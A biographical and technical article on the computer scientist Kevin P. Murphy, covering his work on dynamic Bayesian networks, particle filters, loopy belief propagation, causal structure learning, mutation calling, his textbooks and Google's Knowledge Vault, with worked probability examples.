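# Kevin P. Murphy: career and work in probabilistic machine learning

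## Education, doctoral research at Berkeley and postdoctoral work at MIT, to 2004

Kevin P. Murphy is a computer scientist best known for three textbooks. He works on probabilistic machine learning, in which programs represent uncertainty as probabilities and update them as data arrive. He received his PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2002, then was a postdoctoral researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In 2004 he joined the University of British Columbia in Vancouver, where he was a professor of computer science and statistics. He spent a sabbatical at Google in California in 2011 and, according to his home page, *Kevin P Murphy*, had resigned from the university by 15 May 2012 to work at Google full time. He was a research scientist at Google Brain in April 2023, according to the notice for his talk at the University of Notre Dame, *The four pillars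 of machine learning* (2023). By that November, when UCL (2023) interviewed him for a podcast, he was managing a research team at Google DeepMind.

### Education

Murphy studied computer science at Cambridge, receiving his BA in 1992, and then at the University of Pennsylvania, receiving a master's degree in 1994. His curriculum vitae from the 1990s, *Kevin Patrick Murphy*, lists the master's as an MSE, the title page of his thesis gives it as an M.S., and the author biography at AbeBooks, *Kevin P. Murphy*, gives it as an MEng. He began his doctorate at the University of California, Davis, under Dan Gusfield, and transferred to Berkeley in 1996 to work with the AI researcher Stuart Russell. His early work was on biological sequences. At Pennsylvania he and his adviser David Searls modelled mutation and alignment with automata, and he spent two summers at Los Alamos National Laboratory looking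 for patterns in sequence data. At Berkeley he remained interested in sequences and began using probabilistic networks to model them.

Russell chaired the committee for Murphy's thesis, *Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2002). The other members were the statistician Peter Bickel, Jeffrey Bilmes, who worked on speech recognition, and Michael Jordan, whose classes and weekly meetings Murphy counted among his best learning experiences at Berkeley.

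### From hidden Markov models to dynamic Bayesian networks

Bayesian inference means revising the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence arrives. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability. Multiplying each prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and rescaling the results to add up to one gives the posterior probabilities. For example, a factory pipe might have a 1% chance of being broken, and a sensor might sound an alarm 90% of the time if the pipe is broken and 5% of the time if it is intact. After an alarm, the products are 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 for a broken pipe and 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 for an intact one. The alarm therefore raises the probability of a break from 1% to 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15%, so the pipe is still probably intact.

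This is easy with one pipe, but with a hundred pipes and sensors, a full table of joint probabilities would need an entry for every combination of their states. A graphical model avoids that table by representing the probability distribution as a graph of the variables, in which missing links express independence. If the links have directions, the graph is a Bayesian network, and each variable needs only a small table of its probabilities given its parents, the variables with links into it. Multiplying these small tables together gives the joint distribution.

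For sequences the standard tool was the hidden Markov model (HMM), in which one unobserved discrete state changes step by step and produces the observations. In speech recognition the hidden state might be a phoneme and the observation a measurement of the sound. What a program usually wants is the belief state, the distribution over the current hidden state $X_t$ given all observations $y_{1:t}$ so far, and Bayes' rule yields it recursively:

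$$P(X_t \mid y_{1:t}) \propto P(y_t \mid X_t)\sum_{x} P(X_t \mid X_{t-1}=x)\,P(X_{t-1}=x \mid y_{1:t-1})$$

The sum gives a prediction one step ahead from the old belief state, and the factor in front of it corrects that prediction using the new observation. The program can then discard the old observations, because the belief state contains everything in them that matters for prediction.

The alternative, which Murphy called the classical approach, was to predict the next observation directly from a window of recent ones, using a linear model, a decision tree or a neural network. He objected that a finite window loses earlier observations, that such a model cannot use much prior knowledge, because it concerns things that are not directly observed, and that the approach works poorly with several inputs or outputs at once. He also judged recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state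 forward, unable to capture long-distance dependencies. That was reasonable given the evidence in 2002, but it no longer describes neural networks well.

He was also committed to keeping a whole distribution over the hidden state, not just the best guess. With the whole distribution, a system can detect that it is lost and ask for directions. It can also represent several likely outcomes. For example, a bird flying towards an obstacle will probably swerve left or right, so a good forecast has two peaks. The Kalman filter, the standard exact method for continuous states with linear dynamics and Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise, allows only one peak, and the best single peak is centred on the obstacle.

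HMMs can represent two peaks, but the number of states they need grows exponentially with the number of variables being modeled. An HMM has only one hidden variable, so to model ten binary variables it must treat every combination of their values as a separate state, which makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Each state needs a probability for each possible next state, and since these add up to one, 1,023 of them are free. The transition table therefore has 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 free parameters, which is too many to estimate from a typical dataset.

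A dynamic Bayesian network (DBN) is a Bayesian network for sequences in which the hidden state is split into several variables with their own links across time. Suppose there are ten on-off variables, and each depends on two variables from the previous step. Each variable needs four parameters, which are its probabilities of being on for the four combinations of its parents' values, so the DBN needs 40 in total. A hidden Markov model (HMM) with no constraints on its transition table would need about a million. The DBN can be converted into an HMM that still has only 40 free parameters, as Murphy explained in his book chapter *Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2002), but they are multiplied together across the entries of a huge table, where learning and inference algorithms can hardly exploit them.

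Having only forty parameters does not make exact inference easy, because observations can make the hidden variables dependent on one another. If two independent faults can each turn on the same warning light, they stop being independent once the light is on, because finding one makes the other less likely. Statisticians call this explaining away. In a DBN whose hidden variables share an observation, each new observation has this effect, so the belief state no longer splits into ten small pieces. It instead needs a probability for each of the 1,024 combinations. Giving each variable its own sensor does not help much, because variables that influence their neighbours become correlated through their common past.

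Murphy's slides for *A Tutorial on Dynamic Bayesian Networks* (2002) give operation counts for the simplest case, in which $D$ hidden variables with $K$ values each depend only on their own previous value and share one observation. Each step takes on the order of $K^{2D}$ operations with the flat HMM and $DK^{D+1}$ with the DBN. For ten binary variables, that is about a million against about 20,000. With twenty variables, the DBN's count rises to about 42 million, although its number of parameters only doubles. Most of Murphy's doctoral work was about what to do when a model is small but exact inference still takes too much computation.

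### Sampling part of the state

A particle filter tracks a hidden state by keeping many weighted random guesses and updating them with each observation. Engineers had used versions of it since 1969, and it reappeared in the 1990s under half a dozen names. It works poorly when the state has many dimensions, because the guesses cover the space so thinly that most of them are inconsistent with the data.

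Doucet, de Freitas and colleagues (2000), in *Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filtering for Dynamic Bayesian Networks*, proposed guessing less. Murphy and Russell were the other two authors. They divide the hidden variables into a group $r$ that the program samples and a group $x$ that it can solve exactly once $r$ is fixed, and they use the chain rule of probability:

$$p(r, x \mid y) = p(x \mid r, y)\; p(r \mid y)$$

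Here $r$, $x$ and $y$ stand for whole histories up to the present. Only the second factor on the right needs sampling. Each particle is a guessed history of $r$ together with an exact distribution over $x$, and one step of the filter goes like this:

1. Extend each particle by drawing a new value of $r$ from a proposal distribution. The simplest choice is the model's own transition probabilities.
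2. Weight the particle. With that simple proposal, the weight is the probability of the new observation given the particle's history, with $x$ averaged out exactly by a Kalman filter, an HMM filter or whatever exact method fits.
3. Resample: copy particles with high weights and drop those with low ones. Without this step the weights degenerate, and after a few rounds one particle typically carries nearly all the weight.
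4. If copying has left too many identical histories, apply random moves that leave the target distribution unchanged, to restore some variety.

The gain in accuracy follows from a standard identity. For any quantity $f$ that depends on both groups of variables,

$$\mathrm{Var}[f] = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[f \mid r]\big) + E\big(\mathrm{Var}[f \mid r]\big)$$

An ordinary particle draws both $r$ and $x$, so both terms contribute to the variance of its estimate of $f$. A Rao-Blackwellised particle replaces $f$ with its exact average given $r$, which removes the second term. If that term was nine-tenths of the total, a tenth as many independent samples would give the same precision. Real particle filters use weighted samples, for which Doucet and colleagues proved the corresponding inequality. In practice, the method is worthwhile when $x$ would remain quite uncertain even if you knew $r$.

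Each particle, however, takes more computation to update, so lower variance per particle does not guarantee lower variance for the same computing time. The bound on the squared error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of particles, at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the state space, but the constant in the bound usually grows exponentially with time unless the system has further convenient properties.

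One experiment came from work Murphy had published alone. A robot moves along a corridor of eight cells, each black or white, and has to learn the colours. Its sensor sometimes misreads them and its wheels sometimes slip. It has to work out its position and the map together, because each depends on the other. There are 8 × 2⁸ = 2,048 possible combinations of position and colours, few enough to compute the exact answer for comparison. The filter samples the robot's path and solves for the colours, which works because the cells are independent once the path is fixed.

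In the test run, the robot got stuck in cell 4 for two steps on the way out, and the exact calculation could not recover its position until the robot reached the end of the corridor. With 50 particles, the filter produced almost the same result, including the late correction. An approximation by Xavier Boyen and Daphne Koller, which stores a separate probability for each variable and ignores the correlations between map cells, lost track of the robot. The paper also reports good results with only 100 particles on a 10 × 10 map, which has 2¹⁰⁰ possible colourings, where the robot saw a 3 × 3 patch at a time. The corridor comparison is a set of plots for a toy world, so it gives little evidence about error rates on a real robot. It does show why the two approximations differed, which is that the map cells are independent only given the robot's path, and Boyen and Koller's method did not keep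 the path.

### Loopy belief propagation

Besides sampling, another alternative to exact inference was to run an exact algorithm on networks where its guarantee does not hold. Judea Pearl's belief propagation computes probabilities in a Bayesian network by having each node repeatedly send its neighbours messages that summarise the evidence on its side. The answers are exact if the network has no loops, but messages travelling around a loop can cause the same evidence to be counted twice, and Pearl had warned that the result would not be the true posterior. Communications engineers then found that the decoder for turbo codes, an error-correcting scheme that performed close to the theoretical limit, was equivalent to belief propagation in a network with loops.

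In *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (1999), Murphy, Weiss and Jordan tested whether loopy belief propagation also worked outside error-correcting codes. They compared its results with exact answers on four quite different networks. PYRAMID was a layered network of the sort used in image analysis, and toyQMR was a small random network of diseases and symptoms. Medical experts had built ALARM to monitor patients in intensive care. QMR-DT was a real diagnostic network with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings.

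On the first three, the method always converged, after an average of 10.2, 8.65 and 14.55 iterations respectively, and its answers correlated closely with the exact ones. A simple sampling method, run for comparison with 200 samples, did rather poorly on ALARM and needed 1,000 samples to improve much.

On QMR-DT, loopy belief propagation failed in all four cases for which exact answers were available. The probability it gave for nearly every disease alternated between two quite different values, and the correct probability did not always lie between them.

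What I find most useful to report is the detective work that came next.

 

Murphy and his coauthors suspected the priors, since diseases in the real network are rare, with probabilities around one in a thousand. When they gave toyQMR similarly low priors, it began to oscillate too. When they gave QMR-DT random priors between 0 and 1, it converged in all four cases with good answers, so size was not the cause. They next guessed that the problem was untypical data, since many positive findings are very unusual when diseases are rare. But a version of PYRAMID with deliberately untypical evidence still converged in 98 of 100 runs, and in all 100 under a looser threshold. They left the cause of the oscillation open.

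The obvious fixes did not work. Averaging the two values gave very poor results. Damping, which blends each message with the previous one, stopped the oscillation in three of the four QMR-DT cases, but several of the resulting probabilities were badly wrong. Murphy and colleagues suggested convergence as a quick check on whether to trust the method, and in their experiments the check worked for the plain algorithm. But any point where damping settles is also a fixed point of the original algorithm, so a stable answer can still be wrong. The failures occurred when diseases were rare, as they usually are in medical diagnosis.

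### The thesis and the Bayes Net Toolbox

Both studies assume that the network's structure is already known. In *Learning the Structure of Dynamic Probabilistic Networks* (1998), Friedman, Murphy and Russell studied how to learn the links from data. A network with every possible link always fits best, so a score must penalize complexity. One score they used subtracts $\tfrac{1}{2}\log N$ per parameter from the log-likelihood of the data, where $N$ is the number of observed transitions. In the ten-variable example, giving one variable a third parent raises its parameters from four to eight. With 1,000 transitions, this adds a penalty of 4 × 3.45, about 13.8, so the link is worth adding only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than that. For data with hidden variables, they extended Nir Friedman's structural EM algorithm, which alternates between filling in the missing values statistically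 and improving the network. It finds a local optimum, which may not be the best network overall.

The thesis gathered this work together. In his own summary, *Kevin Murphy's PhD Thesis*, Murphy listed these new technical contributions:

- A way to write hierarchical HMMs, whose states can each generate a whole subsequence, as DBNs. Inference then takes time proportional to the sequence length $T$, where the original algorithm took $T^3$. This was joint work with Mark Paskin.
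- An exact algorithm for smoothing (estimating past states with hindsight) that needs memory proportional to $\log T$ instead of $T$, at the price of a running time longer by a factor of $\log T$. It goes back to a 1997 paper with John Binder and Russell.
- A simple way to use the junction tree algorithm, a standard exact method for graphical models, on data that arrive one step at a time, and new bounds on what exact inference of this kind costs.
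- The factored frontier, a new approximate algorithm that uses no random sampling, developed with Yair Weiss, and an analysis of how Boyen and Koller's method relates to loopy belief propagation.
- Rao-Blackwellised particle filtering for DBNs in general, and for a robot's simultaneous localisation and mapping in particular.
- The extension of structural EM to DBNs.
- Various applications, among them models of freeway traffic.

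He added that the main value of the thesis was perhaps its "catholic presentation of the field". That seems fair, since most of the individual results had appeared in papers with co-authors, but the survey was his own work. It showed that many separately invented models were variants of one kind of object.

Murphy started the Bayes Net Toolbox, an open-source Matlab package, during a 1997 internship at the Cambridge Research Lab of the computer maker DEC, and worked on it again as an intern at Intel in 2000. The user describes a network, and general routines do the inference and learning. Murphy hoped that such packages would discourage people from writing new code, "and new papers!", for every small tweak to an existing model.

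### Object recognition at MIT

By November 2002 Murphy was at MIT's AI lab. MIT lists him among the former postdocs and research scientists of William Freeman, who works on computer vision. With Freeman and Antonio Torralba, he turned from sequences to photographs. The usual object detector of the time examined one patch of an image at a time, but a single patch is often ambiguous. The surrounding image can resolve the ambiguity, and a graphical model is a natural way to use that context. Murphy's list, *Publications by Kevin Murphy*, includes "Using the Forest to See the Trees", a 2003 paper on which he was first author. Its subtitle describes a graphical model relating features, objects and scenes.

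The calculation is the same as in the broken pipe example, with the prior coming from the scene and the likelihood from the patch. To use invented numbers, say a patch looks five times more like a computer screen than like anything else. If half of all office pictures have a screen at that spot, the probability that the patch is a screen is 83%. If only one street picture in a hundred does, the probability for the same patch is less than 5%. A strong prior will therefore also make the system reject a screen that really is in the street.

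Torralba was first author of the companion work on shared features, which won the best poster award at the 2004 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition. It used boosting, which adds up many weak classifiers to make a strong one, to train detectors for many kinds of object together. Detectors trained separately each need their own features and examples, but joint training lets them share features that help detect several kinds of object. For example, a wheel-like curve might help detect both cars and bicycles, so the program can learn it from pictures of both and compute it only once.

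## The University of British Columbia and the textbooks, from 2004

Murphy became a tenured associate professor at the University of British Columbia (UBC), jointly in computer science and statistics. The subjects of his publications in those years included tumour genetics, heart scans, sports broadcasts and the tuning of algorithms. Much of this work followed the approach of his thesis, which was to write down a probability model of how the data arose and then look for an algorithm fast enough to fit it.

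Mark Schmidt and Murphy worked on learning the links in graphical models and on the optimisation methods this requires. Their paper with Ewout van den Berg and Michael Friedlander, on minimising functions that take a lot of computation to evaluate, won a best paper award at the 2009 AI and Statistics conference. With Emtiyaz Khan and Benjamin Marlin, Murphy developed approximations for models of categorical and mixed data. With Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown, he studied how to tune an algorithm automatically by modelling how its performance depends on its settings and using the model to choose which settings to try next. Murphy also co-wrote work with David Duvenaud on image labelling and causal learning.

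### Learning a causal graph from experiments

In the 1990s Murphy, Friedman and Russell had searched for a single network with a high score. With few data, many different networks may fit about equally well, and picking one of them can lead to unwarranted conclusions. Eaton and Murphy (2007), in *Exact Bayesian structure learning from uncertain interventions*, averaged over all of them instead. If $f(G)$ is 1 when graph $G$ contains a certain link and 0 otherwise, the probability of the link given data $D$ is

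$$p(f \mid D) = \sum_G p(G \mid D)\, f(G)$$

The sum covers every directed graph without cycles. There are 29,281 of these on five variables and about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ on nine, too many to list. Mikko Koivisto and Kismat Sood had found a faster method that goes through orderings of the variables in which parents come before their children. How well a set of parents explains a variable does not depend on the order of the parents, so a program can compute that score once and reuse it in many orderings. The running time still grows exponentially, as $d2^d$ for $d$ variables, but Eaton and Murphy's code handled 20 variables in six minutes on a laptop.

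Even with averaging, observation alone often cannot settle which way a link points. The chain X → Y → Z, the reversed chain and the fork X ← Y → Z all imply only that X and Z are independent once Y is known, so telling them apart takes an experiment. Most earlier work assumed a perfect experiment, in which the experimenter sets one known variable to a chosen value. Biologists can seldom do that, because a chemical added to a cell may affect several proteins, and they may not know which.

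Eaton and Murphy added each chemical to the graph as an extra variable with no parents, and learned its links along with all the others. An example with invented numbers shows why this can work. Suppose protein X drives protein Y, so that Y is active 80% of the time when X is active and 10% of the time otherwise. A chemical then raises the share of cells with active X from 50% to 90%. In the graph X → Y, the chemical changes only the probability of X, because Y still responds to X as before. In the graph Y → X, it has to change both the probability of Y, which rises from 45% to 73%, and the probability of X when Y is inactive, which rises from 18% to 67%. The wrong graph therefore needs an extra link from the chemical, and six parameters instead of four. Bayesian scoring penalises the extra parameters automatically because it averages the fit over all their possible values.

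Extra variables would normally add greatly to the exponential computation. With 11 proteins and six chemicals, the figure would be $17 \times 2^{17}$, or about 2.2 million. But since nothing can point into a chemical, only the proteins need to count in the exponent, which reduces the figure to $17 \times 2^{11}$, or about 35,000.

The first test used artificial data from a known network of five variables. The program recovered the direction of only two links from observational data alone. It recovered the whole graph when it had data from perfect interventions on the right variable and was given the target. When it had to infer the target, its results were less certain at any given sample size, but the uncertainty shrank as data accumulated, and it ended with the graphs that the experiment could not distinguish from the true one.

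The real data came from human T-cells, a type of immune cell. Karen Sachs and colleagues had measured 11 signalling proteins in nine conditions, six of them with a chemical aimed at a specific target. In a longer manuscript, *Belief net structure learning from uncertain interventions*, Eaton and Murphy reported that models which learned the targets fitted these data better than models built on a false assumption about the interventions. The better fit is some evidence for the learned targets, but it does not show that every arrow is right. The method assumes that no unmeasured variable influences several of the measured ones, but the accepted map of this signalling network includes proteins that the experiment did not measure. In 2009 Duvenaud, Eaton, Murphy and Schmidt found that some models that were not acyclic graphs predicted the effects of interventions as well as acyclic graphs did,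 or better, on both synthetic and biological data.

The shortcut had a less obvious flaw, which Murphy and Eaton took up in a companion paper from 2007, *Bayesian structure learning using dynamic programming and MCMC*. The shortcut was used for computational convenience, but it gives more prior weight to graphs compatible with more orderings. The fork 1 ← 2 → 3 is compatible with two orderings, since 2 has to come first but 1 and 3 can follow in either order. Each of the two chains through 2 is compatible with only one. If all orderings and parent sets count equally, the fork gets half the prior probability of the three graphs and each chain gets a quarter. The three graphs fit any data equally well, so the posterior keeps these proportions however large the sample is. The program would therefore report a 75% probability for the link 2 → 1, whereas a uniform prior over the three graphs would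 give 67%.

They fixed this with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores a distribution by a long series of random moves. Their version mostly proposes a whole new graph $G'$, drawn using the link probabilities from the shortcut, and sometimes changes a single link of the current graph $G$. It accepts the proposal with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(D \mid G')\,p(G')}{p(D \mid G)\,p(G)} \cdot \frac{q(G \mid G')}{q(G' \mid G)}\right)$$

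where $q$ is the probability of proposing one graph from the other. The correction by $q$ means that the shortcut affects how fast the sampler gets to the answer, but not what the answer is. The user can therefore choose any prior $p(G)$. The samples can also answer questions that the shortcut cannot, such as whether one variable influences another through a chain of links. On 10,000 records from a network with 20 variables, the sampler ranked true links above false ones without error, as the exact shortcut did, and it was significantly better than other MCMC methods at finding indirect paths. Eaton (2007) developed the same sampler in a UBC master's thesis. It still depends on the shortcut for its proposals, so it does not get past the limit of about 20 variables.

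### Finding mutations in tumours

Sequencing machines read DNA in short overlapping fragments, and software aligns them to a reference genome. If ten fragments cover a position in a tumour's genome and three of them show a different letter from the reference, one of the two copies of the chromosome may have a mutation there, or the machine may have made three errors.

SNVMix, a program from a Vancouver group that included Murphy, treats this as Bayesian inference with three hypotheses: both copies match the reference, one does, or neither does. Each hypothesis predicts a different proportion of variant letters, and the program reports a probability for each, according to the software page of BCGSC, a genome research centre in British Columbia.

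A made-up example shows what this adds to a simple cut-off. It assumes that the machine misreads 1% of letters, that one position in a thousand has a mutation on one copy, and that such a mutation appears in half the fragments. Three variant letters out of ten then give a 51% probability of a mutation. Four out of ten give 99%, and 30 out of 100 make it practically certain. A rule that reported a mutation whenever 30% of the letters differed would treat 3 out of 10 and 30 out of 100 as equally good evidence. Some commercial packages used fixed thresholds, and *SNVHMM*, a later paper on the same task, notes that a good one is difficult to choose.

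The expected proportion in a tumour may not be half, because samples contain healthy cells and tumours often carry extra copies of some stretches of DNA. SNVMix can estimate the proportions from the data with expectation maximisation, which alternates between computing the probable genotype at each position and re-estimating the proportions from those genotypes.

Goya, Sun and colleagues (2010) tested SNVMix on RNA from 16 ovarian cancers, checking the results against a separate genotyping technology, and on a breast cancer genome sequenced to more than 40-fold coverage. It outperformed the competing approaches on both. Murphy was one of the paper's 14 authors; Rodrigo Goya was the first author and Sohrab Shah the corresponding author. The paper is therefore better evidence that the approach worked in cancer research than of what Murphy contributed.

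Later work, in which Murphy had no part, addressed two weaknesses. The first was that one set of proportions for the whole genome does not suit regions where the tumour has extra copies. *Mutation Discovery in Regions of Segmental Cancer Genome Amplifications with CoNAn-SNV* (2012) describes a model that accounts for the number of copies. The model found 21 mutations in a breast cancer, all confirmed by experiment, that methods without this information had missed. The second weakness was that a variant found in a tumour may be inherited. Roth, Ding and colleagues (2012), in *JointSNVMix*, analysed tumour and normal samples together to distinguish inherited variants from tumour mutations. Five years later, *Comprehensive benchmarking of SNV callers for highly admixed tumor data* compared 13 programs on pure tumour data, each at its best settings. JointSNVMix was one of five that found more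 than 90% of the known mutations with more than 90% of their reports correct.

### The three textbooks

Murphy wrote his first textbook, *Machine Learning: A Probabilistic Perspective* (2012), over six years, mostly at UBC, where students commented on the drafts. It covers the field in 28 chapters and more than a thousand pages, from basic probability and linear regression to topic models of text. Graphical models appear throughout the book. It has chapters on directed and undirected graphs, exact inference and structure learning, and sections on dynamic Bayesian networks, loopy belief propagation and Rao-Blackwellised particle filtering, the subjects of his doctoral work. A free Matlab package, much of it written by Matt Dunham, implements nearly all the methods.

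The book gives neural networks about 16 pages in the middle and a 14-page final chapter called "Deep learning". Even so, when Murphy announced the book, he listed deep learning among the topics that other machine learning textbooks left out. The book omits reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from occasional rewards. In a draft of *Machine Learning*, Murphy (2011) called it "somewhat less commonly used" and beyond the book's scope.

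2012 was an awkward year to publish a survey of machine learning, because that autumn a deep network won the ImageNet image classification contest by a wide margin, and the field changed quickly. Murphy began a second edition in 2018. In the preface to *Probabilistic Machine Learning: An Introduction*, Murphy (2022) recounts that by March 2020 the draft had reached about 1,600 pages with many topics still to cover, and MIT Press told him to split it. He kept nearly all of the 2012 material, divided it between two volumes, and moved the software from Matlab to Python.

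The introductory volume, which TU Munich's library catalogue lists at 826 pages, devotes one of its five parts to deep neural networks. That part has chapters on tabular data, images and sequences, and covers transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Murphy reduced graphical models to one optional section. He also marked the section on Bayesian statistics as optional, which is a little surprising in a book on probabilistic machine learning.

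Much of the older material went into the sequel, *Probabilistic Machine Learning: Advanced Topics* (Murphy, 2023), which runs to 1,360 pages. After the fundamentals and methods of inference, it has parts on prediction, generation, discovery and action, which correspond to the "four pillars" of machine learning in Murphy's talk at the University of Notre Dame that spring. The part on generation, about systems that produce new images, text or other data, takes up some 150 pages, whereas the 2012 book spent about four on deep generative models. There are now chapters on reinforcement learning and on distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. The sequel is also more collaborative. Murphy credits 24 people with helping to write sections and chapters, including Jeff Bilmes, who had been on his thesis committee.

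### The case for probability

In the preface of the 2012 book, Murphy argues that probability theory offers the best way to make machines that learn from data, because uncertainty turns up everywhere in machine learning. There may be uncertainty about the best prediction, the best model, or what to measure next, and probability theory can deal with all three. He also wanted students to keep a model separate from the algorithm that fits it, so they would not have to learn the field as a "cookbook" of unrelated tricks.

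In the 2011 draft, Murphy gave a more practical reason. In his example, a program that has learned to sort coloured shapes under two labels meets a yellow circle, having seen both yellow shapes and circles under each label. Murphy argued that the program should return a probability, so that it can decline to answer when it is unsure. He pointed to Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and buzzed in only when sufficiently confident. If a right answer wins as much as a wrong one loses, answering brings a gain on average when the probability of being right is above one half, so a program needs that probability as well as its best guess to decide whether to answer.

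Linear regression is a good example of probability as a common language. Least squares picks the weights $w$ that minimise the squared errors, and it needs no probability to state. But suppose that each output is $y_i = w^\top x_i + \varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. The log of the likelihood is then

$$\log p(y \mid X, w) = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 + \text{const}$$

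so the least-squares weights are also the ones that make the data most probable. This is maximum likelihood estimation. Now give each weight a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. Adding the log of the prior and multiplying by $-2\sigma^2$ shows that the most probable weights minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

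This is ridge regression, a standard way to stop a model from fitting noise by penalising large weights. Under this interpretation, the penalty $\lambda$ should be large when the data are noisy or when large weights are implausible in advance. Other assumptions lead to other known methods. A Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak at zero, gives the lasso, which sets many weights to exactly zero. A Laplace distribution for the noise makes regression less sensitive to outliers.

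Someone who never thinks about priors can still use ridge regression and choose $\lambda$ by testing on held-out data. So far, the probabilistic reading explains the method without changing its predictions. Keeping the whole posterior also shows how uncertain each prediction is. Suppose the data are two points, $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$, and the model is a line through the origin with $\sigma = \tau = 1$. Least squares gives a slope of 8/5 = 1.6, and ridge regression gives 8/6, about 1.33. The full posterior is also centred on 1.33, with a variance of 1/6. For an input of 1, it predicts 1.3 with a standard deviation of 1.1. For an input of 10, far from the data, it predicts 13.3 with a standard deviation of 4.2. Ridge regression alone gives the same two predictions without showing that the second is much less certain.

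Murphy's position is less strict than the word "Bayesian" suggests. He avoided the word in the preface to his 2012 textbook because it "tends to elicit very strong reactions", and because the book often uses maximum likelihood, which is probabilistic but gives only a single value for each parameter.

That distinction matters for the main challenge to his view. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used gradient descent to train the network that won the ImageNet contest, and did not compute a posterior over its roughly 60 million weights. Even a Gaussian approximation would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ variances and covariances. Networks like theirs came to dominate the field, which suggests that a program can learn extremely well without Bayesian inference over its weights.

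The success of these networks is consistent with the 2012 preface, because such a network still outputs a probability for each label and is usually trained by maximum likelihood. The cover of Murphy's 2022 book shows a neural network classifying a handwritten digit, with a histogram of its ten probabilities alongside. But the networks' success is a problem for the stronger claim that one should also average over the weights. Eaton and Murphy had cited a proof that averaging over graphs gives better predictions on average, but that guarantee holds only if the model and prior are right, and it is hard to say what the right prior for 60 million weights would be. Murphy kept the stronger idea, and his 2023 book has a chapter of more than 30 pages on Bayesian neural networks. By then it was one approach among many, and I think the main argument for it concerned inputs far from the training data,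 like the 10 in the regression example.

### Reception and honours

Well-known researchers endorsed all three books. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University called the 2023 volume an "amazing tour de force", and Yoshua Bengio wrote that its topics are often missing from graduate students' training. Emily Fox at Stanford may have given the most informative endorsement, since she had repeatedly chosen the 2012 book as the main text for courses at every level from undergraduate to PhD. All of these endorsements appear on Murphy's own page for the book, which is unlikely to include criticism, and two of the endorsers, Hinton and Zoubin Ghahramani, were also affiliated with Google.

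In 2013 Murphy's 2012 book won the DeGroot Prize of the International Society for Bayesian Analysis (ISBA), which goes to a textbook or monograph on statistical inference, decision theory or their applications. The prize committee judges books on their novelty, thoroughness, timeliness and the importance of their intellectual scope, according to ISBA's *DeGroot Prize* page. *Statistics for Spatio-Temporal Data*, by Noel Cressie and Christopher Wikle, also won that year. An earlier machine learning book, by Carl Rasmussen and Christopher Williams on Gaussian processes, had won in 2009.

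Murphy and Nando de Freitas edited the proceedings of the 2012 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. From 2014 to 2017, Murphy was co-editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

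## Research at Google, 2011 to 2022

After getting tenure at the University of British Columbia (UBC), Murphy went to Google on sabbatical in 2011 and "ended up staying", according to the short biography on his UBC page. Neither the biography nor the notice of his resignation in May 2012 gives a reason. One of his UBC doctoral students, Wei-Lwun Lu, followed him and became a software engineer in his group, according to Murphy in *Former students of Kevin Murphy*. By 2022, he was running a team of about eight researchers at Google Brain, the company's deep learning group, according to Podchaser's *Probabilistic Machine Learning & Generative Models, with Kevin Murphy* (2022).

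At Google, Murphy had far more data and often many more co-authors. He was often the last author, a position that in machine learning usually goes to a senior team member and gives little information about who did what.

### Knowledge Vault

Freebase was the largest open-source knowledge base of the early 2010s, but in October 2013 it had no place of birth for 71% of the people in it and no nationality for 75%. In *Knowledge Vault*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014) tried to fill such gaps automatically by extracting facts from the whole web. Murphy was the corresponding author of the paper, which lists its nine authors alphabetically.

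Knowledge Vault stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Barack Obama, place of birth, Honolulu), with a probability that the triple is true. It computes this probability in three stages.

The first stage extracts candidate facts. To find marriages in English text, for example, the system takes couples already listed in Freebase, finds sentences that mention both partners, and learns which wordings tend to connect them. It then looks for those wordings around other pairs of names. Other extractors use web page layout, tables, and the labels that some site owners add for search engines. Together, all the extractors produced about 1.6 billion candidates, including about 1.2 billion from page layout and only 9.4 million from tables.

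Many of these candidates are wrong, because a page may be mistaken or an extractor may misread it. For each relation, a classifier therefore combines the extractors' evidence, using each extractor's average confidence score and the square root of the number of sources in which that extractor found the triple. The square root keeps very widely repeated facts from dominating.

The second stage estimates a prior from the facts already in Freebase, without using the web pages. One method finds chains of links that predict a missing link. For instance, if two people are parents of the same child, they are probably married. For predicting where someone went to college, the rule "the same place as a sibling" was right 55% of the time but found only 2% of the answers. Logistic regression combines many such weak rules. The other method is a neural network that represents every entity and relation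 by about 60 numbers and computes the probability of a triple from them.

Dong and colleagues compared these methods by AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random true triple above a random false one. The rules scored 0.884 and the neural network 0.882. Combining them raised the score to 0.911 because they had different strengths.

The third stage fuses the prior with the extracted evidence. In the broken pipe example, Bayes' rule did this by multiplying the prior by the likelihood. Knowledge Vault instead trains another classifier to weigh the two, which avoids having to write down a full probability model of how errors get onto web pages and into the extractions. A classifier's raw score $s$ need not be a usable probability, so the last step, called Platt scaling, fits a curve on separate data:

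$$P(\text{true} \mid s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(as+b)}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ stretch and shift the scores until they match the observed frequencies as well as possible.

For example, the system gave a probability of only 0.14 to the claim that the ice hockey player Barry Richter attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, which it had extracted from two rather indirect sentences. The prior raised the probability to 0.61, an almost tenfold increase in the odds, because Freebase recorded that Richter was born and raised in Madison.

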